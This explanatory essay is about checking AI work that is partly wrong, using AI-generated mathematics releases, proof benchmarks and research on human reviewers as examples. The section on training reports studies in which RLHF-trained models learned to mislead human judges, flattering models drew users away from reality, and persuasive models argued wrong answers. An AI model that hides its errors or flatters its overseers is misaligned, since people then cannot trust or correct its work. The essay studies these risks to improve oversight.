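# Checking AI work that is partly right and partly wrong when people can no longer follow it

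## What it means to check work that is partly right

Mixed-accuracy output is AI work in which some parts are correct and others are wrong, with nothing to mark which is which. Most of it comes from large language models, which are programs that learn from large amounts of text to produce more of it, including mathematics and computer code. An agent is a model that works through a task over many steps, running programs or looking things up as it goes. A competent person can check what these systems write by reading it, but not when the text arrives faster than people can read or deals with subjects the available readers do not understand. Both now happen in mathematics, where right and wrong are about as clear as in any field.

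### The October 2026 release

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. They report results on 372 problems, and the public repository sorts them into 372 families of related papers. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took the equivalent of roughly three hours of computing on its ChatGPT Pro service. Dent reported in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026) that most results came from a single prompt to a single agent.

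The papers are hard to read. *What the Machine Invented* (Xie, 2026) surveys 38 of the families and describes manuscripts of 170 to 200 pages, full of nested limits and parameters that a reader has to trace across many sections. One family contains nine closely related papers. The release includes a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question about how well computers can approximate the answers to hard problems. It also includes the first proof that a whole strip of the plane contains no zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which governs the spacing of the prime numbers.

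About 42% of the main results came with a proof in Lean, a proof assistant that mechanically checks every step of a proof written in its formal language. For the rest, *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), an index of the computer-science results, quotes a notice in the repository that "some of the unformalized results could have issues." Anyone who receives mixed-accuracy output is in the same position and has to find out which parts have issues.

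On 7 October, a day after releasing 722 manuscripts, OpenAI withdrew three of them because of a sign error, a plus where there should be a minus or the reverse. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), the error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and the construction that two dependent papers used. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) count another fourteen manuscripts that had needed repairs by 10 October, and add that this is normal at the frontier of mathematics.

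Anyone can count the manuscripts and families, but the number of problems attempted, about 4,000, is OpenAI's own round figure, reported in TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). The 42% is 300 divided by 719. Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026), a digest of reporting by The Verge, gives OpenAI's count as 300 formalised top-line results out of the 719 manuscripts left after three of the 722 were withdrawn. The percentage therefore covers headline results, and a manuscript may contain many other results. In five of the families that Xie examined, Lean covered only a companion result.

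The counts of withdrawals and repairs come from a revision history that OpenAI keeps in the repository, but sources differ slightly on the numbers. Signal Desk reported "more than a dozen" revisions as of 8 October. *Primes between 8th powers?* (2026), a sceptical note from the middle of that month, gives twelve. Liu's *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) still gave three withdrawals and fourteen repairs in November, as the count for the first days. These figures date from October and don't include any later corrections.

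The fault rate among the manuscripts is unknown because nobody has published how many of the 722 had been examined closely by then. If readers had gone through all of them with care, the seventeen faulty ones (three plus fourteen) would give a rate of 2.4%. If they had gone through only a hundred, the rate among those would be 17%, with hundreds still to read. There is good reason to treat seventeen as a minimum, since Liu reports that an AI reviewer later went through eleven of the preprints and found a nontrivial mistake in every one, though the main conclusions survived.

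The share of published results that are wrong also depends on how many of the 4,000 attempts failed. Suppose, with invented figures, that the model solved 336 of the 4,000 problems and produced a wrong proof that looked right for 1% of the other 3,664. That makes about 37 wrong proofs. If everything that looked right were published, roughly one result in ten would be wrong, even though fewer than one problem in a hundred led to a convincing wrong proof. Harder problems lead to more failures, and so to more chances for convincing mistakes. How many of those mistakes are published depends on how the proofs are checked before release, and requiring a Lean proof is a much stricter check than a second look.

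### Lists and chains

One wrong sign invalidated three manuscripts, but the same error in a table of unrelated values would have made only one entry wrong.

Separable output is work whose parts stand alone, so that one error spoils only its own part. A list of facts is the plainest case. Chained output is work whose later parts depend on earlier ones, so that one error can spoil the conclusion, as in a proof. The difference shows up as soon as one puts numbers in. Take 100 claims, each with a 99% chance of being right, independently of the others. On average, one of them is wrong. As a list of facts this is decent work, since the reader gets about 99 truths and one falsehood. Now let the same 100 claims be the steps of an argument in which each step rests on the one before. The argument is sound only if every step holds, and the chance of that is

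0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

The chance that the list contains no error at all is also 37%. The accuracy has not changed between the two cases, only the price of a mistake. Longer chains get worse quickly, as these chances of a fully sound argument show:

| Accuracy per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

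Each tenfold increase in length needs a tenfold cut in the error rate just to stay in the same place.

Real chains do better than the table suggests, for two reasons that this calculation leaves out. First, errors cluster. Suppose there are ten errors across ten proofs of 100 steps each. If the errors are spread at random, three or four proofs have none. If all ten errors are in one proof, the other nine have none, although the accuracy per step is still 99%. Second, when a step is broken, the argument as written fails to establish its conclusion, but the conclusion may still be true. Mathematicians often patch such gaps, as they did in the fourteen repaired manuscripts. So 37% is the chance that the argument needs no repair, and the chance that the theorem is true may be a good deal higher.

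Most real work is partly separable and partly chained. The October release is largely separable: if the paper on one problem fails, the papers on most of the other 371 are unaffected. But the work within each paper is chained, and some papers depend on others. One 62-page paper proves that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary polynomial equation has a solution in fractions, a version of Hilbert's tenth problem. Leech and colleagues point out that its proof depends on two other new results from the release, neither of which anyone had confirmed at the time. If each of the three papers independently had a 90% chance of being sound, the stated proof would have a 73% chance of holding. A perfect check of the 62-page paper alone could raise that only to 81%, because the other two results would still be unconfirmed.

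Shared parts have the same effect. Xie describes three papers that construct counterexamples to well-known conjectures about the algebras attached to groups. All three use one architecture, so a defect in it could affect them all. A checker with little time can therefore learn something about all three papers by spending a day on the common construction, rather than about only one by spending it on that paper's closing pages. Even when one step in a chained work fails, other steps may still be sound. Xie's survey rests on the idea that a lemma inside a failed proof can be valid and useful by itself, which means treating the parts of a chained work as separable when deciding what to salvage.

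### Two ways for a checker to be wrong

A checker is whoever or whatever judges the work. It may be a person, another model, a suite of software tests or a proof assistant. Two numbers describe how good it is. Its catch rate is the share of wrong items that it rejects. Its false alarm rate is the share of correct items that it rejects. (The technical literature often uses "true negative rate" for the first and "false negative rate" for the second, counting a valid item as a positive. The names are confusing, because a "false negative" here is a correct proof thrown out, while in medicine it is a missed disease.)

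Neither the catch rate nor the false alarm rate means much alone, because a checker can catch every error by rejecting everything or avoid every false alarm by accepting everything. Liu therefore aims for the highest catch rate possible while keeping the false alarm rate below a small fixed limit.

When most of the work is right, false alarms dominate in a way that surprises people. Take 1,000 separable claims of which 990 are right and 10 are wrong, and a checker with a catch rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 10%:

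| | Rejected | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 wrong claims | 9 | 1 |
| 990 right claims | 99 | 891 |

The checker has cut the error rate from 1% to about 0.1%, since only one of the 892 claims it passed is wrong. But it has also rejected 108 claims, and 99 of those were correct. Somebody now has to review the rejected claims, and will find that eleven out of twelve complaints are groundless. If that person is busy, they will probably stop taking the complaints seriously, and then the 90% catch rate will no longer mean that 90% of the errors get fixed.

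In chained work, a checker's false alarm rate and its rate of catching errors both compound, as the errors themselves do. A checker that wrongly objects to just 1% of correct steps has a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of raising at least one objection to a flawless 100-step proof, so it would reject most such proofs. To keep that chance under 5%, it could object to no more than about one correct step in 2,000. Catching errors also makes a large difference. If each step of a 100-step argument is 99% likely to be right, the whole argument has a 37% chance of being sound. If a checker finds 90% of the errors and each of those is fixed properly, one step in a thousand is still wrong, and the chance of a sound argument rises to 90%.

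An error rate is only informative if its unit is stated. A checker that rejects 5% of correct work is a mild nuisance if that means 5% of whole proofs, but close to useless if it means 5% of steps.

The catch rate is hard to compute because it depends on the total number of wrong items, including those that everybody missed. In the first days after the October release, readers and OpenAI identified seventeen manuscripts that needed withdrawal or repair. The catch rate was 85% if there were twenty such manuscripts in all and under 9% if there were two hundred, and nobody can tell which from the seventeen corrections alone.

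### Verdict, location, severity, repair

"Checking" also covers several different jobs, and a checker can be good at one and poor at another. At a minimum, a checker gives a verdict on whether the work is sound. That may be enough for a separable item, such as a wrong date in a list, which can be struck out. But a verdict that a 200-page proof contains an error somewhere is almost useless to the person who has to act on it. They need the error's location, meaning the step or claim that is wrong. Others can then test the objection for themselves. If a checker objects to the sign in an equation, a reader can redo that equation without having to trust anyone about the other 199 pages.

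The next step is to judge how severe an error is. It may leave a theorem untouched, weaken it, or destroy it, and the size of the mistake on the page doesn't show which. In October a single wrong sign invalidated three manuscripts, but a wrong sign in a sentence of the introduction would have been a typo. Models have particular trouble with this distinction. *K2-Horizon* (2026), the technical paper for a family of openly available models, observes that they tend to conflate important errors with harmless typos, since both can come down to a couple of symbols. Some systems therefore judge severity in a separate step. In one that Liu describes, one agent proposes possible errors and a second sorts each proposal into "Not-Real", "Minor" or "Substantial".

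The severity of an error also depends on what other work relies on it. Nobody could have judged the sign error properly from the first manuscript alone, because two thirds of the damage was in other papers.

The last job is repair, the only one that adds new material, which then needs checking too. Liu describes a mathematician, Q. Tang, who used AI models to write a proof of a conjecture in representation theory. An AI reviewer caught a major error in the first draft, and a model repaired it. Three further AI reviews of the repaired proof found nothing, but the first reviewer then caught another error that broke the proof again. One round of checking and fixing shows, at best, that one known fault is gone, not that the fixed version is correct.

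The distinction also affects how to read the October figures. A withdrawal means that someone judged the manuscript wrong, located the error and considered the damage serious, but had no repair at hand. A revision means that all four jobs were done, to somebody's satisfaction. Most of the unformalised manuscripts did not even have a verdict at that stage. The repository's own catalogue, as Xie notes, lists their review status as "unchecked", and it gives the same status to at least one manuscript that does have a Lean proof.

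### What the checker has to work with

How hard it is to check a piece of work depends as much on the checker as on the work. A mathematician from another field may be unable to follow a manuscript that an expert could check in a week. It helps to separate four situations, because a method that is excellent in one may be useless in another.

In the mildest case, the checker could judge the work but lacks the time. Submissions were already rising before October. The preprint server arXiv, where mathematicians and physicists post papers ahead of publication, received 284,486 submissions in 2025. *K2-Horizon* reports that this was 53% more than in 2022, and that the first nine months of 2026 were up another 30% on the year before. As a rough estimate, at an optimistic one week per manuscript, one referee would need nearly fourteen years without a holiday to check the 722 manuscripts in the OpenAI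 release. At three hours per result, the computing for all 372 results amounts to about 46 days of thinking on a single ChatGPT Pro subscription. In principle, more referees would solve this, as would choosing sensibly what to read first, or checking a sample if a statement about the whole batch is enough.

Next, the checker may need help as well as time, because they cannot find the fault unaided but could recognise it if someone pointed to it or broke the work into manageable pieces. Xie describes a topology paper whose verification requires about 1,700 lines of calculation. Several intermediate statements hold only up to an unspecified nonzero factor, and they are then used in a test where the sign matters. A specialist could check any single line, but keeping track of what all 1,700 imply together is a different kind of task, and a machine assistant might help with it. Researchers use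 the term scalable oversight for methods meant to let people supervise systems that outperform them at the task in hand, and most of those methods address this situation.

In the third situation nobody can follow the work, but a mechanical check exists. On 20 November 2026 the mathematician L. Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Anthropic's model Claude. According to Liu, it came as a Lean formalisation of about 17 million lines with a short explanatory note. Someone reading one line per second without stopping would need more than six months to finish, and would understand very little of it. Lean, a proof assistant, can check that the proof establishes the formal statement, but people still have to read that statement to judge whether it expresses what mathematicians meant. This can leave them with far less to read. For the October result on the zeta function,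 Leech and colleagues compare a 199-page paper with a formal statement of nine lines. Test suites provide a weaker check of this kind for software. A machine can run them without anyone reading the code, but they cover only the cases that somebody thought to include.

Sometimes the work cannot be checked at all, because the checker cannot judge it, with or without help, and no program can test it. This is rare in mathematics, which consists of crisp tasks, meaning tasks with clear criteria for success that experts agree on. If the same model is asked which of the 372 results deserves ten years of follow-up work, or how a government should prepare for the next such release, the task is fuzzy, because the criteria are unclear and experts disagree. Even the catch rate is meaningless when work cannot be checked, since it depends on someone eventually being able to tell which items were wrong.

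A person in that position might instead try to examine how the model reached its answer. This was mostly impossible for the October release. OpenAI published summaries of the model's reasoning for ten of the 372 results, and TechSpot noted that outside researchers had no access to the model itself. The remaining evidence is indirect, mainly the model's record on other work that somebody was able to check. How far that record carries over to a different kind of work is a separate question.

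## Why people miss errors in work that is mostly right

A checker who understands the work and has time to read it will still miss some errors, and may miss a larger share as the work improves. As errors become rare, people stop expecting them and come to trust a source that is usually right. Training an AI on people's approval removes the errors that people notice and leaves the others. A system that makes fewer mistakes per page may also produce many more pages to check.

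### Rare errors

When most of the work is right, most of a checker's objections are false alarms, as in the earlier example of 1,000 claims. The next table shows how this comes about as the work improves. It again has 1,000 separable items, and a checker with a catch rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 5%:

| Wrong items | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Share of objections that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
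| 200 | 160 | 40 | 40 | 80% |
| 20 | 16 | 4 | 49 | 25% |
| 2 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 50 | 3% |

From the first row to the last, the work becomes a hundred times more accurate, but the number of objections falls only from 200 to about 52.

This would apply to software as much as to a person. But the table uses a fixed catch rate of 80%, while people catch a smaller share of errors as errors become rarer.

The evidence comes from visual search, in which people look for a target among distracting objects. In the original experiment, Wolfe and colleagues cut the share of images that contained a target from 50% to 1%, and people's miss rate rose from 7% to 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Researchers have since found the same effect with baggage X-rays, driving hazards and medical images.

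Experts at work also miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, mixed 100 test mammograms into the normal workload of a hospital's breast screening service over nine months. Half of them showed cancer, but cancer was still present in only about 1% of the whole workload. The radiologists missed 30% of the inserted cancers. Later, six of the fourteen radiologists read all 100 mammograms in one sitting, knowing that it was a study, and missed 12% of the same cancers. They also raised somewhat more false alarms than in the clinic (27% against 20%), though that difference could be chance. The two settings differed in more than how common cancer was, but one would expect radiologists to try harder when they believed the patients were real, and they still missed more cancers in the clinic.

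People seem more likely to miss a target when its particular kind is rare, not only when targets in general are rare. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92% of the kinds that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. If reading is similar, a reviewer who regularly finds missing citations in AI-written papers may still be bad at spotting a rare sign error.

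Psychologists disagree about why people miss rare targets. One explanation is that people who seldom see a target become more willing to answer "nothing here". Fleck and Mitroff argued in 2007 that many searchers see the target but are used to answering quickly, and that they catch many of their own misses if they can correct their last response. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for a letter T among Ls, and asked them after a quarter of the trials whether they had been thinking about something else. In most of their analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the increase in misses when targets were rare.

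Each explanation for missed errors suggests a different remedy, but few of the obvious remedies have worked. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe and colleagues tried seven, including making people answer more slowly and having two people search together. Only short bursts of trials with feedback and many targets improved the detection of rare targets, and they also raised false alarms. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, unequal rewards made people better at finding rare targets than equal rewards did, but rarity still had more influence than reward.

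All these experiments used images. Checking a proof or a program takes reasoning as well as search, so the percentages don't apply there, though a reader's mind can wander just as easily on page 150 of a manuscript. Better work still helps even if people catch a smaller share of the errors. If the number of wrong items in the table drops from 200 to 20 and the catch rate drops from 80% to 60%, people miss eight errors. That is twice as many as the table gives, but far fewer than the original 40.

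### The cost of vigilance

Paying people to stay alert gets expensive if their pay depends only on how accurate the finished work is. As the AI improves, the cost of sustaining any effort at all grows without limit. The economists Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon have shown why, and *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) proves a more general version of their result.

Workers need a larger bonus to make checking worth their effort when the AI makes fewer errors. Suppose, with invented figures, that checking an item takes effort that a worker values at $1 and catches 80% of errors, and that the employer pays a bonus for every item that turns out right. If the AI gets 20% of items wrong, checking raises the chance of a correct item by 16 percentage points, from 80% to 96%, so the bonus must be at least $6.25 to make checking worthwhile. If the AI gets 2% wrong, checking raises the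 chance only from 98% to 99.6%, and the bonus must be at least $62.50. At 0.2%, it must be at least $625, and nearly all of that money rewards workers for items that the AI had right anyway.

Paying for each real error found is far cheaper than paying for correct items. With 2% of items wrong, $62.50 per error is again enough, but the employer pays it only 16 times per 1,000 items. The total is $1,000, compared with about $62,000 in bonuses for correct items. But somebody has to confirm that each reported error is real, which may be impossible if the worker was the best available judge. The worker's income also depends more on luck as errors get rarer.

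Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, a summary of Bastani and Cachon's research, concludes that a rational organisation may delay a better system, use it unsupervised and accept occasional failures, or prefer a less reliable system because it keeps people engaged.

### Trust in a source that is usually right

Even people who make an effort tend to check a trusted source in ways that confirm it. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments in which people knew that an AI model was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time".

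In the first study, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, a constructed language. They answered each question alone, discussed it with GPT-3.5, an early chat model, and then answered again. The researchers had picked the questions so that the model's answer was right on exactly three of the four. Alone, people were right 55% of the time, when guessing would have scored 50% on average. After talking to the model they were right 71% of the time, which was less than the 75% they would have scored by copying its answers.

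As checkers of the model, these people did more harm than good. The model was wrong on 192 of the 768 questions, and they ended up with the right answer on 72 of those, a catch rate of about 38%. But they also rejected roughly 103 of its 576 right answers, a false alarm rate of about 18%. False alarms outnumbered catches despite the lower rate because the model had three times as many right answers as wrong ones.

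Even the 72 successes depended partly on luck. In 20 of them, the model simply gave the right answer this time. In 40, people got the model to contradict itself or pieced the answer together from several lines of questioning. Looking for contradictions works only if a model's mistakes are inconsistent, and a better model may make the same mistakes every time.

Half of the participants also read arguments for both answers before the conversation. They moved less towards the model's answer and did better on the questions the model got wrong. Their overall accuracy was 73%, compared with 69% for the others, but this difference could be due to chance.

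In the second experiment, people had more time and better tools. The 106 freelancers read GPT-4's answers to 48 questions on similar subjects, again right 75% of the time, and spent about 20 minutes researching each question online. Half of them had a list, written by GPT-4, of points to look up to test its answer. Participants scored 73% with the list and 74% without it. Ten other people, who did the research without seeing any AI answer, scored 73%. Two of those ten scored higher than all 106 who had seen GPT-4's answers, though this may mean little with so small a group.

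The online research made people more confident in the model's answers, including the wrong ones. Partway through, the researchers introduced a bonus of $15 per correct answer, but it did not prevent this. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people grew more confident in the conclusion whenever they found support for any of the claims around it.

Work that is mostly right provides plenty of such support. Suppose a wrong answer contains ten claims, nine of them true, and a reader looks up three at random. There is a 70% chance that all three are true, in which case a reader who started out 75% sure of the answer can reasonably be about 81% sure. In the other 30% of cases, the reader finds the false claim and drops the answer. Averaged over wrong answers of this kind, a sensible reader's confidence should therefore fall from 75% to about 57%, but in the experiment, average confidence in wrong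 answers rose.

Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed a more hopeful experiment from 2022, in which Bowman and colleagues found that people working with an unreliable model did better than either the people or the model alone. Bowman and colleagues credited this partly to careful cross-examination, but in their data on factual questions, people sent fewer messages before right answers (4.5 on average) than before wrong ones (5.6). A replication showed a larger gap, 3.6 against 5.8. This pattern would appear if people answered for themselves when they knew the answer and otherwise deferred to the model. That is a good strategy, but it depends on people knowing things that the model doesn't, so it becomes less useful as models learn more. The evidence is only a correlation, and hard questions may cause both long conversations and wrong answers. The pattern also did not appear on reading-comprehension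 questions.

### Reasonable-looking steps

When an agent does the work, the checker can look at the trace, the record of what the agent did and why. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how well people find errors using traces. Each study involved twelve employees of a large technology company and an agent that browses the web.

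The study began with an ordinary trace, a long list of actions with summaries and screenshots. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Ten of the twelve attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent had not found the price of a youth ticket and had estimated it. Only three people noticed, and none of them got the right answer. Another participant saw that the agent was not using the official website but trusted it anyway.

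The researchers then tried three shorter displays on finished tasks. People recognised 39% of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a written justification linked to screenshots, and 65% with a "specification", which listed what a correct answer had to satisfy and the assumptions the agent had made. Each display came with different tasks, so some of the gap may be due to the tasks. But people's explanations suggest that the displays mattered too. Those who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent had gone about the task sensibly. One wrote, "I think the overall process looks quite reasonable." A flowchart shows the agent's plan, which can be reasonable even when the agent has misread a price.

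For the last study, the researchers linked the specification to the full trace, so that people could click a requirement or an assumption to see the evidence for it. People took an average of 230 seconds to correctly recognise a wrong answer, compared with 271 with the ordinary trace. Overall, they judged 77% of answers correctly, compared with 73%. But when they accepted a wrong answer, they were more confident in it, rating their confidence 4.8 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.6. With twelve participants, the gains in speed and accuracy could both be due to chance. The evidence for the rise in misplaced confidence is only slightly stronger.

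People may have missed errors partly because a green tick appeared beside every requirement the agent reported as met, including any it reported wrongly. They also tended to check what was easy, such as the arithmetic or whether a screenshot matched the text, while the error was somewhere else.

Professional programmers take similar shortcuts. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, cite research in which experienced developers assumed that a coding agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi also describe "approval fatigue", in which an agent asks for permission so often that its user stops paying attention. In their view, the problem gets worse over time because people who leave the work to a machine lose the skills they need to check it.

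### Training that leaves the convincing errors

Training can also change which errors there are to find. Developers train language models partly on human feedback. People rate or compare answers, and training makes the kinds they prefer more likely. But raters can only mark down errors they notice.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that a model makes 100 errors in a batch of work and raters notice 60 of them. Training then removes 50 of those 60 and none of the other 40. The model now makes half as many errors, but raters notice only 10 of the remaining 50. Their catch rate has fallen from 60% to 20%, although they are as careful as before, and they still miss 40 errors. To them, errors seem to have fallen to a sixth of the original number, when the total has halved.

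It would be worse if training also taught a model to present its mistakes more convincingly, because raters would then miss some errors they used to notice. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) was an early test of this. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the technical name for this kind of training.) People judging the models' answers under time limits found them more convincing after the training, but the answers weren't correct more often. People also accepted wrong answers more often than before, by about 24 percentage points on reading-comprehension questions and 18 on programming tasks.

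Later evidence covers parts of this process. Mitchell and colleagues cite findings that flattering models agree with users more often than other people would, and that users prefer and trust these models. They also cite an analysis by Sharma and colleagues of real conversations with Anthropic's model Claude, in some of which users' beliefs drifted away from reality and the users rated the conversations favourably. If developers train on such ratings, they reward the drift. Mitchell and colleagues infer from these findings that a feedback loop could result, but they have not measured it. The findings concern flattery and personal beliefs rather than errors such as a wrong step in a proof, but they do show that people can approve of something inaccurate.

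Recchia and colleagues' experiments probably show a mild form of the problem, because nobody had trained their models specifically to persuade the participants. They cite Roger's (2024) argument that a demanding test of oversight should use a model rewarded for convincing its evaluator. They also report that when Khan and colleagues (2024) had models argue for an assigned answer that was right only half the time, stronger models persuaded judges more often, which made the judges less accurate.

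The same selection happens with any checker used in training. If developers reward a model for passing a fixed set of software tests, the bugs that remain will mostly be ones the tests don't cover. Some researchers worry about using AI for AI safety research for this reason, since the surviving flaws would be the ones reviewers can't see. To find out whether this selection has happened, a developer needs a check that wasn't used in training.

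### More output than anyone can check

The number of errors that get through depends on how much work there is as well as on how good it is. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, writes it as

errors that get through = volume × error rate × share of errors missed.

If output triples, the error rate halves and checkers miss the same share as before, the number rises by half, since 3 × ½ = 1.5. In practice the share missed is likely to rise too, because the number of checkers does not triple. The next table starts from 1,000 items, of which 2% are wrong, and a catch rate of 80% on whatever the checkers read:

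| | Wrong | Caught | Get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 items, 2% wrong, all checked | 20 | 16 | 4 |
| 3,000 items, 1% wrong, all checked | 30 | 24 | 6 |
| 3,000 items, 1% wrong, 1,000 checked | 30 | 8 | 22 |
| 3,000 items, 0.2% wrong, 1,000 checked | 6 | 1.6 | 4.4 |

If the checkers can still read only 1,000 items, more than five times as many errors get through as at the start. The number they catch falls from 16 to 8, so a manager who tracks only caught errors will think that quality has doubled. Even when the error rate falls to a tenth of what it was, slightly more errors get through than at the start.

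Checkers who are short of time could also read everything faster. Some evidence on the effect comes from research Naito cites on patent examiners, who had fewer hours for each application after a promotion. They searched less and granted more patents, and the patents they granted were less likely to be valid.

Submissions are rising in several fields where anyone can submit work, according to figures collected by Naito. Authors who started using language models posted between 24% and 89% more preprints than before, depending on their field and background. The Japan Patent Office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as the month before, and the trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting. About one in twenty papers at two large computer-science conferences in 2025 contained at least two references that were probably invented, and all of these papers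 had passed peer review.

Hiring more reviewers helps only for a while if the amount of work to review keeps growing by a fixed percentage each year. At 30% a year, the workload catches up with a doubling of reviewers in 2.6 years. Naito therefore proposes limiting how much work enters review. The model behind this proposal uses assumed growth rates, and nobody has fitted it to a real institution.

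### When better models do need less checking

Less checking is often enough when a model makes fewer mistakes and the volume of work stays the same. If 200 of 1,000 items are wrong, a checker who catches 80% of errors lets 40 through. If a better model gets 20 wrong, at most 20 get through, even if the checker stops reading altogether. With an 80% catch rate to begin with, cutting the error rate more than fivefold makes up for losing all checking, provided that the remaining errors do no more harm than the old ones. If output also triples, the error rate has to fall more than fifteenfold.

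The view also holds for someone who needs a single answer. If the error rate halves, so does that person's risk, however many answers the model gives to other people. But the number of answers does matter to an institution that has to deal with every failure. Naito replies to the argument that the absolute number of failures is what counts where errors can do severe harm.

Checking also helps less when the checkers know less than the model. The participants who talked to GPT-3.5 would have done better to accept all its answers. Recchia and colleagues cite Vaccaro and colleagues' (2024) review of 106 experiments, which found a similar result. Combining people with AI typically did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better than the people, but beat both when the people were better. These results are a reason not to let poor checkers overrule a good model, but accepting every answer leaves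 the model's error rate unchanged, and that rate may still be too high.

People also have to judge correctly how much checking a better model needs. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) argues that better AI improves joint results only if workers' beliefs about it lead them to put their effort in the right places. Someone who overestimates a model will check its work too little.

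It is much easier to decide what to check when the errors are predictable. According to Wharton's summary of their research, Bastani and Cachon favour systems that are reliably strong at some tasks and reliably weak at others, because people can then concentrate on the weak ones. Suppose that 24 of the 30 errors in the 3,000 items fall within a known group of 300. Checking only that group, at the same 80% catch rate, leaves about 11 errors in the whole batch, while checking 1,000 items at random leaves about 22.

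## How error rates differ from task to task

People can focus their checking on a model's weak spots only if someone has measured where those are. An error rate is the number of wrong items divided by the total, so it depends on what counts as an item, which attempts are included in the total, and who judges what is wrong. Each of these choices can change the rate by tens of percentage points, even when everyone agrees on the facts.

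### Thirty-nine proofs, several error rates

First Proof is a project in which research mathematicians give AI systems problems that they have solved but not yet published. Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof Second Batch*, describe the second of its three rounds so far. In May and June 2026 they ran four systems on ten problems, with a limit of 24 hours and no human help. One was OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro by itself. The others were harnesses, meaning software that calls one or more models many times and has them check and revise the work. A server error left one harness without an answer to one problem, so there were 39 proofs to grade. At least two expert referees read each proof without knowing which system had written it, and the editors then settled on a verdict:

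| Verdict | Meaning | Proofs |
|---|---|---|
| Essentially flawless | Only matters of style remain | 5 |
| Minor revisions | A few errors that are easy to fix, or correct mathematics with poor references | 12 |
| Major revisions | A flaw that takes significant work to fix | 3 |
| Reject | No clear way to save the strategy | 19 |

First Proof counts the top two verdicts as passes, so 22 of the 39 proofs failed, or 56%. A reader who wants to use a proof as it stands would count everything below flawless as a failure and get 87%, while one willing to make major repairs would count only the rejections and get 49%. The failure rate per problem is 30%, because seven of the ten problems received at least one passing proof. That figure is useful only to someone who has all four systems and referees to decide which proof to keep.

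The error rate also depends on which attempts are counted. Momus, a harness from Princeton whose runs had technical faults, accounts for nine of the 19 rejections. Without it, 13 of 29 proofs failed, or 45%. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) uses the second-round proofs to test automatic checkers, and leaves out one of the four systems because its proofs contain so many errors. That is reasonable for testing checkers, but it makes the remaining proofs a poor guide to how often AI systems go wrong.

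Even one system's score can be ambiguous. ProofCouncil, the harness that lost an answer to the server error, received passing grades on six of the ten problems set, or six of the nine it answered. Abouzaid and colleagues find it plausible that it would have solved the missing one too. When First Proof (2026) announced the next round's results, it described ProofCouncil's new score of nine as two more than before, which implies that the earlier score was seven.

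Developers can also select among attempts before the error rate is measured. OpenAI acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that its staff had picked the best of a few attempts for some problems in the first round. If each attempt has a 30% chance of being right, picking the best of four independent attempts lowers the error rate from 70% to 24% (0.7⁴), provided that whoever picks can recognise a correct proof.

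Error rates also depend on how the judge marks the work. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) contains two marking policies for proofs. The first follows the standard of a mathematical olympiad, so a missing argument that isn't routine is a substantial error even if the intended strategy is clear. The second accepts expert-level sketches, so the same gap is minor as long as the proof states the claim it needs and gives a coherent route to it, and nobody has found a reason why the route fails. A proof with such a gap can therefore count as wrong under the first policy and right under the second.

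The number of referees who must agree has a similar effect. *RMA* (2026), which also uses First Proof problems, labels a first-round solution correct only if every assigned expert accepts it. If three referees each independently have a 90% chance of accepting a correct proof, a majority will accept it 97% of the time, but all three will accept it only 73% of the time.

AI judges tend to grade generously. *QEDBench* (2026), a study of university-level proofs, found four judges whose average marks were higher than those of human graders by up to 0.18, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.36. The best system tested had an average of 0.91 from the human graders. An AI judge can also fail unnoticed. *Viva La Vida* (2026) describes a run in which three AI checkers reviewed a false proof. Two rejected it for mathematical reasons. The third returned only a technical error, but the software stored this as a rejection,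 so the record showed a unanimous verdict.

### Research mathematics

The first round of First Proof, in February 2026, had no formal grading. Howlett (2026) reported in *First Proof is AI's toughest math test yet. The results are mixed* that, in the organisers' own tests, AI models produced confident proofs of all ten problems, of which two were correct. OpenAI thought that at least five of its own ten attempts, by an unreleased model with some human guidance, were probably correct. It had included a sixth until outside mathematicians examined it. According to Liu, most assessors accepted six solutions by Google DeepMind's agent Aletheia, and *RMA* notes that Aletheia released nothing for the other four problems. Its error rate was 40% or zero, depending on whether unanswered problems count as errors.

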